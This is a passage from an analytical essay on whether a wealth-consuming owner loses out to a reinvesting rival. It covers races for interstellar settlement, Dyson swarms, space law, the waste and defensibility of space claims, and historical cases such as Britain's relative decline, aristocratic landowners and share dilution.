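|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 light years | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 99 light years | 4.7 times |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,099 light years | 3.5 times |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Never | The same |

The last row matters because probes can't keep getting faster. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a particle beam, and dust is also a hazard. Sandberg calculates that the gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or 99.7 percent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

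A therefore loses little by leaving ten years after B if B set off slowly and A has the resources to travel near the top speed. If B also travels at the top speed, A reaches every place B aimed for ten years after B does.

B can also respond to A's plans. Sandberg argues that if two groups start together and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places and use its extra energy to make them faster. In a contest function, this corresponds to unlimited decisiveness, so B, with 89.5 percent of the wealth in year 20, would win the whole prize.

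A has a chance if it can surprise B, or if both have the resources to reach the top speed. Sandberg suggests that a weaker group might do best to launch early and in secret, because waiting until everyone's technology is mature favours the richer side.

Launching early can also be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of the solar system's resources spends them all on reaching a destination 200 light years away, and gets there in 240 years. The second group's probes would need 361 years. But if the second group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least 7 years, but if it takes more than 40, it can't overtake the first group.

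The first group could have done the same, so its mistake was spending its whole fortune on one long journey. An owner like B, which habitually reinvests, seems less likely to make that mistake.

### What it costs to launch towards every galaxy

Whether A has the resources to send probes at the top speed depends on how much each probe requires. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach. The title refers to one version of the plan, which uses about six hours of the Sun's output.

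Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else it needs from the material of an asteroid. A fixed launcher, such as a magnetic gun, accelerates the probe, which then needs fuel only for braking. The six-hour version uses fusion rockets and travels at 80 percent of light speed. A version with antimatter rockets travels at 99 percent, reaches about 4 billion bright galaxies, and uses 2 hours and 20 minutes of the Sun's output. It sends 40 probes to each galaxy, because dust will destroy most of them on the longest journeys.

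If A controlled 10.5 percent of the Sun's energy, it could power the whole antimatter version in 22 hours. With 1.4 percent, it would need a week. One full set of launches requires a fixed amount of energy, which A could supply even with a very small share.

A would still have to start on time. If A and B begin launching at the same moment and at the same speed, and A starts with the galaxies at the bottom of B's list, A is ahead on the way to 10.5 percent of the galaxies by the time the two have together launched towards all of them. But B needs less than three hours to launch towards every galaxy by itself, so if A starts a day late, it is behind everywhere.

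These low costs depend on some bold assumptions:

- **Tiny replicators.** Each weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Nobody has built anything like this. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing a gram can turn soil, air and sunlight into an oak.
- **Full automation.** Machines can do any task that people can do, and can copy anything that happens in nature.
- **A Dyson swarm.** This is a huge collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines build it by taking the planet Mercury apart. It turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power, and the launchers waste half of that.
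- **Reliable probes.** They keep working for billions of years, repair minor damage, and brake without outside help.

The weight of the replicator makes the largest difference. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes, the figure from a 1980 engineering design, as an upper limit. At that weight, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the rocket. The antimatter version would take 4,390 years, so A, with 10.5 percent of the energy, would need about 42,000 years. Almost none of the reachable galaxies would drift out of reach during that wait, but B would finish tens of thousands of years earlier.

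Even the light version is easy to power only for someone who already has a Dyson swarm. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, according to Ord. At that rate, powering the antimatter version would take nearly 3 billion years, or about eight months per galaxy. A's prospects in distant space may therefore depend on what happens much closer to Earth.

### The contest for the solar system

Some writers on space governance divide the competition into three stages. Owners compete first for control of the Earth, then for the Sun's energy, and finally for other stars. On this view, the first two stages mostly determine who wins the third, because an owner that dominates the Sun's energy can launch the fastest probes and could use lasers or missiles to stop anyone else from leaving.

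A small lead could matter a great deal in the second stage because solar collectors can power the mining and manufacture of more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up material, turn it into collectors and put them into orbit. They take the whole planet apart in 31 years, but they remove most of its mass in the last four.

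Suppose A and B start with equal amounts of equipment in space, and each owner's equipment doubles every year until collectors surround the Sun. B gets two thirds of the Sun's energy if it starts one year before A, and 97 percent if it starts five years before. B could also shade A's collectors by putting its own closer to the Sun.

In this race, a short head start can offset a large advantage in wealth on Earth. Suppose B is 8.5 times as rich as A and starts with 8.5 times as much equipment. If equipment doubles every year, A could cancel out that advantage by starting about three years earlier. If it doubles every month, about three months would be enough. An owner with a small share could win much of the Sun by moving first, provided nobody stopped it, while a consuming owner that arrived a decade late might get almost nothing.

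One objection to this argument is that if a one-year delay would be decisive, everyone with the technology will see that and start at once, so no large gap may open up. But this helps A only if A has the technology and enough savings to buy equipment at that moment.

Another objection is that the contest could be decided before anyone industrializes space. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and economic growth, has argued that one country could outgrow all the others on Earth. His argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, for example because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. A country that starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade could then produce a growing share of world output.

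For example, suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and each grows at an annual rate of 0.1 percent per unit of its size. At first the larger grows at 6 percent and the smaller at 4 percent, and both rates rise as the economies expand. After 10 years they have reached 150 and 67, so the larger has 69 percent of the total. After 15 years they have reached 600 and 100, and the larger has 86 percent.

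In this example the larger economy pulls ahead even though both save equally, whereas A fell behind only because it saved less than B. The condition about trade is needed because trade and shared inventions would let the smaller economy benefit from the larger one's growth. The leader needs more than half because the smaller economies could pool their resources. Davidson suspects that enough of this growth could happen on Earth alone to make one side dominant. If so, consuming would harm A earlier than the three-stage argument suggests.

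Sceptics also doubt that anyone could build a Dyson swarm unnoticed. Much of the technology doesn't exist, and developing it quickly might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme. Sending power across the solar system and protecting electronics from radiation are hard problems. Rivals would probably have years to copy the project or object to it.

Ignoring space may not keep A safe, though. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders who leave space resources unused may be unable to stop an attacker who uses them to build a giant laser or redirect an asteroid. A reply to it notes that large, thin structures in space are fragile, and a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck one. If so, the side on Earth would have the advantage at first, but could lose it once the side in space had far more energy. A may therefore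 have some time to respond if it acts well before B's swarm is complete.

### What owners may claim today

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. A country can't acquire an asteroid by planting a flag on it, using it or occupying it. The ban refers to nations, but most lawyers think companies can't own celestial bodies either, because the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

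Some countries let companies own what they extract in space. A 2015 American law gives citizens rights to the asteroid and space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The United States and its partners take the same position in the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space. They compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the sea. Critics reply that mining is a form of appropriation, which the Outer Space Treaty bans.

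Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx brought back samples from asteroids, and few people objected to the space agencies keeping them. This sets a modest precedent for owning material taken from an asteroid. But if B takes a whole asteroid apart, the distinction between a place and its contents no longer holds, because B would own all of the material without ever having claimed the asteroid.

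Sunlight is even less regulated. Spacecraft already use it freely, and no treaty limits how many collectors one owner can put around the Sun. Existing law would therefore let B build most of a Dyson swarm, though governments might change the law once they noticed the construction.

Access to Earth orbit is already partly first come, first served. Satellite operators need radio frequencies that don't interfere with one another, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, keeps the register of who uses which. Operators file through a government, and in most cases later applicants have to work around earlier ones. Operators have seven years to start using what they filed for, which discourages claims that exist only on paper.

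This system rewards filing early more than wealth. In the late 1980s Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It kept several of them after other countries objected, and leased some out. A small owner could claim a share of space in a similar way, but only if others respected its filing and didn't require it to build as fast as B.

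More is now at stake because companies plan to put data centres in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would run AI on solar power. Fewer than 20,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. Google plans to test the idea with two satellites in a project called Suncatcher.

Such satellites work best in orbits with almost constant sunlight. Room in these orbits is limited because operators have to avoid collisions. If one company fills them, later arrivals may have to accept worse orbits or pay for more batteries. These plans are a long way from control of the Sun, but the satellites' owners would gain experience and equipment for the next step.

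### Sharing out space in advance

Owners could instead agree on who gets what before anyone can take it. The telecommunication union already does this for some geostationary services, setting aside positions for every country, including those without satellites. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for countries to share the benefits of lunar resources fairly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

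If eight billion people divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each would get two and a half, with at least 100 billion stars. Auctioning the galaxies instead would give more to the rich, but it would also raise money that everyone could share.

Which rule the owners choose, and when they agree to it, matters greatly to A. Suppose A and B are the only claimants, and each bids a tenth of its wealth in an auction.

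| Rule | A's part if they divide space in year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Auction | 50% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Open race that the richer side always wins | Even chance of everything | 0% | 0% |

An auction in year 20 would raise 1,558. If A and B split the money equally, A would pay 164 and get 779 back. It would gain 615 and a tenth of the reachable universe, which is far better for A than losing the race.

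An early agreement would also let A keep consuming without losing its claims, because its share of space would no longer depend on its later wealth. As in its other bargains with B, A should settle early, even if it gets less than half. It might also trade some distant galaxies for safety closer to home.

The agreement would do little for A if B could ignore it later. Police can't chase a probe already travelling at 99 percent of light speed, and a radio message sent a year after launch would take about a century to reach it. A would need to inspect B's probes before launch to check that they were programmed to stay out of A's galaxies. Machines that follow their programming might make such an agreement more reliable than a human promise, provided B couldn't secretly launch others with different orders.

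## Would a race for space waste its prize, and could the winners hold it?

If A and B can't enforce an agreement about space, they will probably race for it, and a race can use up much of the prize's value. If two prospectors each spend $60 to reach a $100 nugget, they have spent $120 between them, more than the nugget is worth. A galaxy is also worth less to the winner if someone else can take it later. How much A loses by consuming therefore depends on how much the race wastes and how securely the winner can hold what it gets.

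### Why the frontier would spend everything

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that a race would be wasteful. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers spreading from star to star. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and builds a colony from local material. The colony then launches its own seeds, most of which die on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever lands first.

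A line of colonies advances at a speed that depends on the length of each hop and how long it takes:

speed of advance = length of hop / (time at the oasis + time in flight)

For the expansion to continue, each colony must launch enough seeds for at least one to survive on average. Suppose one seed in 1,024 survives a 20-light-year hop at half the speed of light. A colony can build one seed at first, and that number doubles every ten years, so it needs 100 years to build 1,024 seeds. The flight takes another 40 years, so the colonies advance 20 light years every 140 years.

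If the colony waited ten more years, it would have two surviving offspring instead of one, but its descendants would fall behind those of colonies that launched sooner. Hanson concludes that at the leading edge, only one seed from each colony survives on average. Any group that averaged more than one could launch earlier or aim further, and would pull ahead.

If the colonies in one line spend half of what they build on themselves, they need 110 years to build enough seeds, so they advance 20 light years every 150 years. After 100,000 years they are about 950 light years behind, and others own everything in front of them. Colonies that spend only a tenth on themselves are about 150 light years behind. Even if most settlers start out wanting to enjoy what they own, after enough hops only those that spend everything on expansion are left at the frontier.

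The same pressure can justify putting far more resources into each seed. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, a seed twice as tough, facing half the danger along the whole route, would have a one-in-a-million chance. Colonists would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into the tougher seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists wouldn't stop to use resources that take a long time to exploit, which may include most of a star's light. Colonists who fell behind wouldn't stop to use them either, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, because they would be hurrying to catch up. But Hanson notes that a second, slower wave might use what the first left behind. A's machines could perhaps follow B's and use these slower resources.

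### Consuming later instead of never

A might also avoid falling behind by putting off its consumption. A's probes could do what B's do until there was nothing left to claim, then turn to whatever A wants. The extra instructions would be tiny compared with the blueprints and navigation data any probe needs. If they slowed A's probes by a trillionth, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, and random differences in dust and routes would matter far more.

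In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually leave A with nothing. In ours, the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, and there may not be many generations of selection. A civilization might reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops. For longer journeys, Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86 percent further by stopping to regain its speed every billion years. Regaining speed continuously would raise that to only 90 percent. A journey to the edge of the reachable universe might therefore take dozens of stops, rather than the hundreds of millions it would take in hops of 20 light years.

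Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one voyage. He gives his assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants, so he offers them as a baseline rather than a firm forecast.

Few people have the patience to put off consumption, but A can program machines to do so. The machines can also check their orders against backup copies, so A's probes needn't gradually turn into pure expanders. A could even consume heavily on Earth while its probes consumed nothing.

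This resolves the worry that B would leave A behind, but not the worry about waste. If B's probes burn nearly everything they find and A's probes have to do the same, A will own many burnt-out stars. But an owner that wants to consume has no reason to burn anything in the last region anyone settles. This region could be large if the hops are long, since half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

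### How much speed is worth buying?

Suppose an owner has a fixed amount of mass, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and turns the rest into energy to launch them. Sandberg shows that if the conversion is perfect, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

| Mass turned into energy | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Years behind a light signal after 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
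| 10% | 0.44 | 129,000 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 15,500 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 504 |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 5 |

Going from the third row to the fourth saves 500 years on a journey of about 100,500 years, but the owner launches only a tenth as much mass. An owner with no rivals would never make that trade. But in a race, 500 years could decide who gets every star on the route, so sharply falling returns don't necessarily stop the waste.

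Gas and dust set a speed limit, and at that limit neither owner could gain a lead by spending more, so the spending race would stop. Reaching the limit seems to take few resources compared with the prize. Armstrong and Sandberg's launches towards every reachable galaxy would fit within the solar system's resources at a γ of 2, or 87 percent of light speed. At a γ of 12, roughly the limit for a compact probe, each kilogram takes 11 times as much energy to launch, and even a perfect rocket needs about six times as much starting mass to stop the same payload. The launches would therefore take about 70 times as much energy, or at most the resources of 70 solar systems, while the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars.

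Sandberg concludes that racing for speed would use up only a very small part of the resources settlers can reach. He worries more about the number of probes. Once everyone's probes travel as fast as possible, small random delays decide who lands first, and each extra probe gives its owner another chance. Competing to send more probes could therefore use up any amount of resources.

He also warns that using resources too early could be wasteful, because the universe is getting colder and some kinds of computation need less energy at lower temperatures. He cites an estimate that early use could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. An owner who fears losing its galaxy still has a reason to use it early.

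### Two owners and two galaxies

A model from an online discussion in 2026 shows how much a lottery like this could waste. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn some of what it owns to improve its chances, which are set by the ratio form of the contest function with m = 1. Each then burns a quarter of a galaxy, half of everything it owns. On average, each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, but if they had split the second galaxy peacefully, each would have had a whole one.

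This follows from the general result that each side spends m/4 of the prize, where m is decisiveness. If decisiveness is 0.1 instead of 1, each owner spends only a fortieth of a galaxy, or 5 percent of what it has. Decisiveness would be about 1 if probes worked like lottery tickets. It would be much lower if a few probes almost always got through and extra ones made little difference to who landed first.

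Low decisiveness helps A even more when the owners are unequal. Suppose the owners' shares of the first galaxy match their year-20 shares, so A owns 10.5 percent.

| | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A burns | Everything it has | 24% of what it has |
| B burns | 24% of what it has | 3% of what it has |
| A's chance of winning the second galaxy | 32% | 50% |
| What A has afterwards, on average | 0.32 galaxies | 0.58 galaxies |

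At m = 1, the owners together burn about a third of a galaxy, so both could gain by agreeing not to race. If they split the saving equally, A would get 0.49 galaxies and B 1.51, out of two.

Waste looks large in the model partly because the prize is only as big as what the owners already have. If they start with equal halves of one galaxy and compete for 100 more, both will burn everything they own, even at m = 0.1, but that is only one galaxy out of 101. A race that starts in one solar system can be extremely wasteful early on without losing much of the total. Waste matters more in later contests, when the owners already hold a large part of what there is.

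In the model, owners can also burn half a galaxy whenever they like, but a star like the Sun releases its energy over about 10 billion years. If the race to settle a galaxy lasts 100,000 years, an owner can use only about 0.001 percent of the stars' energy before it ends, even by collecting all their light. Owners could avoid this limit if they learned to turn matter into energy quickly, for example by feeding it to small black holes.

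Hanson never estimated what fraction of the resources a race would destroy, and his model is compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. One participant in the discussion, who used to think Hanson was probably right, now puts the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources at about 30 percent. The physics of speed makes a low figure reasonable, but we can infer little from it about the resources used to send huge numbers of probes or to fight over each star when they arrive.

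### Could anyone take a settled galaxy?

Both Hanson and Sandberg assume that settlers can usually keep what they claim. In Hanson's 2008 version, even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. Sandberg argues that owners could dissipate their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up a lot of its own and gain nothing. This threat wouldn't deter B if B only wanted to get rid of A.

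In a November 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge argues that defenders would have the advantage in a war between mature civilizations that each control a galaxy. The Milky Way and Andromeda, for example, are 2.5 million light years apart. An attacker with a giant laser sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can hit a star, because stars move predictably, but not a habitat that has changed course at random in the meantime.

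A heavy projectile can steer towards a moving target, but the light from its launch arrives first, which gives the defender some warning. If the projectile travels at 90 percent of light speed, the defender could have up to 280,000 years, and at 99 percent about 25,000. A small sideways push at a great distance will make the projectile miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it.

An invasion fleet has to slow down, which would probably be visible from far away. It then has to fight a whole galaxy's industry without supplies from home. The defender can make all three kinds of attack less rewarding by spreading out over billions of small habitats that keep changing course. If attackers would always lose more than they gain, whoever settles a galaxy first will keep it.

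The physics critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* calls the conclusion of Millidge's essay "probably right" but rejects several steps in the argument. For example, the essay's black-hole "shadow zones" wouldn't shelter anyone, because black holes bend light around themselves and focus it.

The critique's main objection is that laser beams spread. Millidge has mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide lighting up a spot a few hundred kilometres across. By the standard formula, infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre would spread to a radius of about 29 million kilometres on the way from Andromeda. To keep the radius to 300 kilometres, the mirror would have to be almost 100 million kilometres wide. (The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

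A wide beam could still be deadly. If the attacker used the power of 260 million Suns, everything inside the spot would receive almost 30 billion times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. The defender's best protection is the size of its galaxy. Even if the attacker spent only a thousandth of a second on each spot, it would need over 8 billion years to sweep the Milky Way.

The critique also says that deflecting a projectile takes far more than a small push. Moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in its last 4,000 seconds might take the defender 10^20 joules, about three months of humanity's energy use. But the attacker would have needed about a million times as much energy to launch it at 90 percent of light speed. Even in year 40, B is only 72 times as rich as A, so A would still have a large margin.

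Seeing the projectile in time may be harder. If A first sees it one light-hour away, A has less than seven minutes to respond, because the light took an hour to arrive and the projectile is close behind it. A therefore needs sensors that can spot it much farther away.

Two other objections matter for A. Scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, so spreading out doesn't make a civilization invisible. Millidge also assumes the two sides are equal, but as noted in the critique, they usually won't be. Spreading out may also mean using a star less efficiently, since the most efficient way to use one may be to build large structures around it, which are easy to hit.

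People also disagree about whether settling space would make humanity safer. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settlement could make annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the scholar Phil Torres, calls a similar account of conflict in space largely flawed. Distance could support either view, because it makes attacks harder but also makes rivals harder to watch and agreements harder to enforce.

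### War close to home

Millidge's defenders are safe because they have distance, warning and room to spread out. A satellite near Earth has very little of these. Anyone can calculate the path of a satellite 500 kilometres up. A laser can reach it in about two thousandths of a second, and a missile within minutes. A one-kilogram object that hits it at 10 kilometres a second releases as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. The satellite can dodge, but each manoeuvre uses fuel, and it can't go far without leaving the orbit where it is useful.

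Debris makes attack easier still. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, the collision left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Any of them could wreck another satellite. An attacker with few satellites of its own might not mind making an orbit unusable.

If attacking near Earth takes few resources, both A and B will struggle to protect their first solar collectors. While B has few collectors, A's ability to destroy them might give A a say in how the owners divide the Sun's energy, though B could strike first to remove the threat.

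A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the decisive race to surround the Sun with collectors may be only 10 to 35 years away. If so, B could defeat A long before either owned a galaxy that was easy to defend.

### Four kinds of race

A race for distant space could be wasteful or not, and the claims it creates could be secure or insecure. One commenter in another online discussion gave about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. If the two questions are independent, combining this with the 30 percent chance of a wasteful race gives rough odds for each of the four cases.

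| | Claims are secure | Claims are insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Race is cheap** | 56%: A can keep consuming if its probes leave on time | 14%: A reaches galaxies easily but has to keep arming to hold them |
| **Race is wasteful** | 24%: A has to put off consuming until the race ends | 6%: A can never safely consume |

These odds come from two people's intuitions. The two risks are probably correlated, since owners who fear attack will also use more resources on weapons. The table is more useful for showing when A's share of wealth matters.

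If the race is cheap and claims are secure, A needs only enough wealth to launch a full set of top-speed probes at the same time as B. After that, A can consume as much as it likes without losing a galaxy. B may grow richer from its own galaxies, but it can't profitably take A's.

In the frontier Hanson described in 2008, competitors waste resources racing for stars, but the winners' claims are secure. Relative wealth matters a great deal while there are still stars to win, and much less afterwards. A therefore has another reason to reach an agreement with B early, because both would keep the resources they would otherwise waste on the race.

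If the race wastes little but claims are insecure, arriving first does little to determine who keeps the territory. B can build up its forces for millions of years and attack when it is ready, so A has to keep matching some fraction of B's military spending. A's share of wealth therefore matters as it does on Earth, and A still loses control by consuming. If the race is wasteful and claims are insecure, A also arrives with little left to defend itself.

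Insecure claims would especially hurt owners whose values limit their growth. An owner might refuse cruel or deceptive methods, spend heavily on protecting fragile people, or stop to consider whether expansion is a good idea. These choices may lose it part of the race, but it can keep what it wins if claims are secure. Otherwise, they put it at a disadvantage for as long as the competition lasts.

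Agreements can reduce the waste if every owner wants something besides the race. Even an owner who only wants as many galaxies as possible might accept a deal that gave it more. But an owner who values speed or burning resources for its own sake, which some writers call a "locust", has nothing to gain from slowing down.

The commenter who gave the 80 percent figure expects that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. That estimate assumes that all value is lost if attackers have the advantage and none is lost if defenders do. The second assumption is too optimistic if the race itself is wasteful. The same commenter also gives about a 40 percent chance that someone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The kind of defence Millidge describes would not help against that.

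Other owners could try to stop anyone from creating locusts, or from launching probes that behave like them, but they would have to act early. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules, but once growth slows, no one can catch those who left first. Stopping them before they leave would take an authority able to inspect every launch, and if B controlled that authority, B could keep A's probes on the ground too.

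## Who has kept control while their share fell, and how?

Many states, families and firms have grown richer while losing share to others that grew faster. Britain is much richer than it was in 1870 but produces a far smaller share of the world's output. British landowners fell behind industrialists decades before their rents fell. Founders of AI companies often own a shrinking share of firms whose value has soared. Some of these owners and states lost much more control than others, and wealth explains only part of the difference.

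### Britain since 1870

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated every country's past output. His last estimates, which stop in 2008, show Britain's share of world output falling by more than two thirds while its people became about seven times richer.

| Year | Britain's share of world output | Income per person (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 9.0% | 3,190 |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 4,920 |
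| 1950 | 6.5% | 6,940 |
| 1973 | 4.2% | 12,030 |
| 2008 | 2.8% | 23,740 |

Total output grew about 14-fold, nearly as much as A's wealth grows in 20 years. The Maddison Project has income figures up to 2022, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). Britain's share today is roughly 2 percent.

The nineteenth-century figures are uncertain. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* explains that Maddison worked backwards from recent incomes, while other researchers compare what incomes could buy at the time. The two methods give different estimates of Britain's lead over the United States. Notes reproduced in Baselight's *Historical data* put the two countries level in 1880 and Americans 26 percent ahead by 1907–1909. The United States certainly overtook Britain, but the estimated date depends on the method.

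Britain fell behind partly because other countries industrialized, and some of them had many more people. So its history can help show what a falling share does to a country, but not how much of the fall came from a failure to save.

Britain lost most of its power over others. Around 1920 it ruled about a quarter of the world's people, but it left India in 1947 and most of its African colonies in the 1960s. In 1889 Parliament committed the navy to matching the next two largest fleets combined. That target depended on what rivals built, so Britain could keep meeting it only by growing as fast as they did. In 1922 Britain signed a treaty accepting equality with the American navy, although its own ships were by then far more powerful than those of 1889. The dollar gradually replaced the pound as the main international currency.

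A falling share doesn't explain all of this. Colonized peoples fought and campaigned for independence, and two world wars forced Britain to sell foreign assets and borrow heavily. But the Suez crisis of 1956 looks like a fairly clear loss of relative power. Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound until their troops withdrew, and Britain gave in within weeks. By then, British people were more than twice as rich as in 1870, but their government needed help from a much richer one.

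Britain kept its self-government, security and prosperity, partly with the help of allies. In 1940, before it had nuclear weapons and before the United States entered the war, the Channel, the navy and the air force prevented an invasion. But Britain couldn't have defeated Germany without the Soviet Union and the United States. It has belonged to NATO since 1949 and has had nuclear weapons since 1952, though it gets the missiles for its submarines from the United States.

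The Netherlands and Denmark have governed themselves since 1945 without nuclear weapons, which suggests that allies mattered more than the weapons did. Germany had occupied both countries in 1940 despite their neutrality, and they regained their independence only because larger powers defeated Germany. Britain's nuclear weapons are probably best seen as insurance against its allies failing to help.

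Neither explains Britain's prosperity, which came largely from trade and technology. Much of that technology was invented in countries that had overtaken Britain. B's growth could make A richer in the same way if B kept trading and sharing its inventions.

Britain also had a friendly successor in the United States, through good judgment or luck. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a say in any canal across Central America, and soon afterwards it stopped planning for a naval war with the United States. Such concessions don't always make a rising power friendly. The two countries also shared a language, large investments and, later, enemies, and B may have no such ties to A.

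### British landowners before and after 1880

In the early 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) begins around 1880, when these families still dominated Parliament and the cabinet, even though their relative economic position had been declining for decades.

Farm rents rose by about a quarter or more between 1850 and the late 1870s. But agriculture's share of national income fell from about 20 percent in 1851 to 10 percent in 1881, according to Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's *British Economic Growth* (1962). A landowner in 1875 was therefore in much the same position as A, with a rising income in an economy that was growing faster. Yet W. D. Rubinstein found that great landowners made up more than half of the wealthiest people in Britain until about 1880.

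Then steamships and railways brought cheap American grain to Europe. Wheat prices fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and average rents fell by more than a quarter by 1900. Other prices fell too, so landowners' purchasing power fell by less than their rents. But many estates owed mortgage interest and family allowances that were fixed in pounds, so these payments took a growing share of their income as rents fell.

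Landowners' political losses don't follow the same timetable.

| Change | What landowners lost | Farm rents at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 Reform Act | Many seats that a single patron could fill | Depressed by low grain prices |
| 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws | Tariffs that kept grain prices and rents up | Rising in the following decades |
| 1867 Reform Act | Their weight among town voters | Rising |
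| 1872 secret ballot | The power to check how tenants voted | Rising |
| 1884 Reform Act | Their weight among rural voters | Falling |
| 1888 county councils | Local government by landowning magistrates | Falling |
| 1911 Parliament Act | The House of Lords' veto over most laws | Recovering slightly |

The changes between 1846 and 1872 came while rents were rising or about to rise, so falling income can't explain them. Relative decline explains them better, since manufacturers wanted cheap food for their workers and people in the growing towns wanted seats. The threat of disorder, discussed earlier, mattered too. But landowners still held most seats in the Commons after all these reforms, so losing an advantage in the rules didn't immediately remove them from office.

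Other losses followed from falling income. Members of Parliament had no salary until 1911, and landowners paid for much of county life themselves. Families that could no longer afford this withdrew from politics, shut their country houses and sold land. Later research suggests that less land changed hands around the end of the First World War than the quarter of England that historians long cited. Taxes added to the pressure, as the top rate of death duty rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949.

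The Parliament Act doesn't fit either explanation neatly. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government stayed in office after two elections in 1910, and the king agreed to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords wouldn't pass the Act. They passed it by 17 votes. It let them delay money bills by only a month and most other laws by about two years.

The dukes of Westminster owned large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, where rents depended on the city's growth. They were richer than ever in 1911, when the House of Lords lost its veto, but they lost as much power there as peers who had lost their fortunes. More money wouldn't have saved the veto, because landowners had controlled the Lords through inherited seats, while voters without such seats controlled the Commons and had the king's support.

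Property law protected most of what landowners kept. Governments taxed estates but didn't seize them outright, and owners could sell farmland and buy shares in the industries that had outgrown farming. Irish landlords got particularly good terms under a 1903 law, through which the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 percent bonus for selling. Those who sold before Irish independence were paid for land they might have found much harder to defend afterwards.

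Guy Shrubsole estimates in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England. But Piketty calculates in his book on inequality that farmland, which was nearly two thirds of British wealth around 1700, is now less than 2 percent of it. Landowners' share of the country's wealth therefore fell much more than their share of its land. This outcome suits owners who want a home, a forest or a farm, but it is poor for anyone who wants land in order to govern.

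### How new shares shrink an old stake

Company founders usually give up part of their share on purpose, because they need other people's money. Suppose A owns 20 of a firm's 100 shares, each worth $10, and the firm sells 100 new shares to B at that price. A's stake falls from 20 to 10 percent, which is called dilution. A's shares are still worth $200, because the firm has another $1,000 in cash, but A's voting power has halved.

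Stakes shrink quickly if the firm raises money this way repeatedly. If a firm issues 10 percent more shares each year, a 50 percent stake falls to about 7 percent in 20 years, even if the owner never sells any.

A pre-emption right lets an existing owner keep its percentage by buying part of each new share issue. In the example, A could stay at 20 percent by buying 20 of the new shares, but they would cost $200, which an owner who consumes may not have. British law gives shareholders this right by default, though they can vote to waive it. Most American companies grant it only to investors who negotiate for it.

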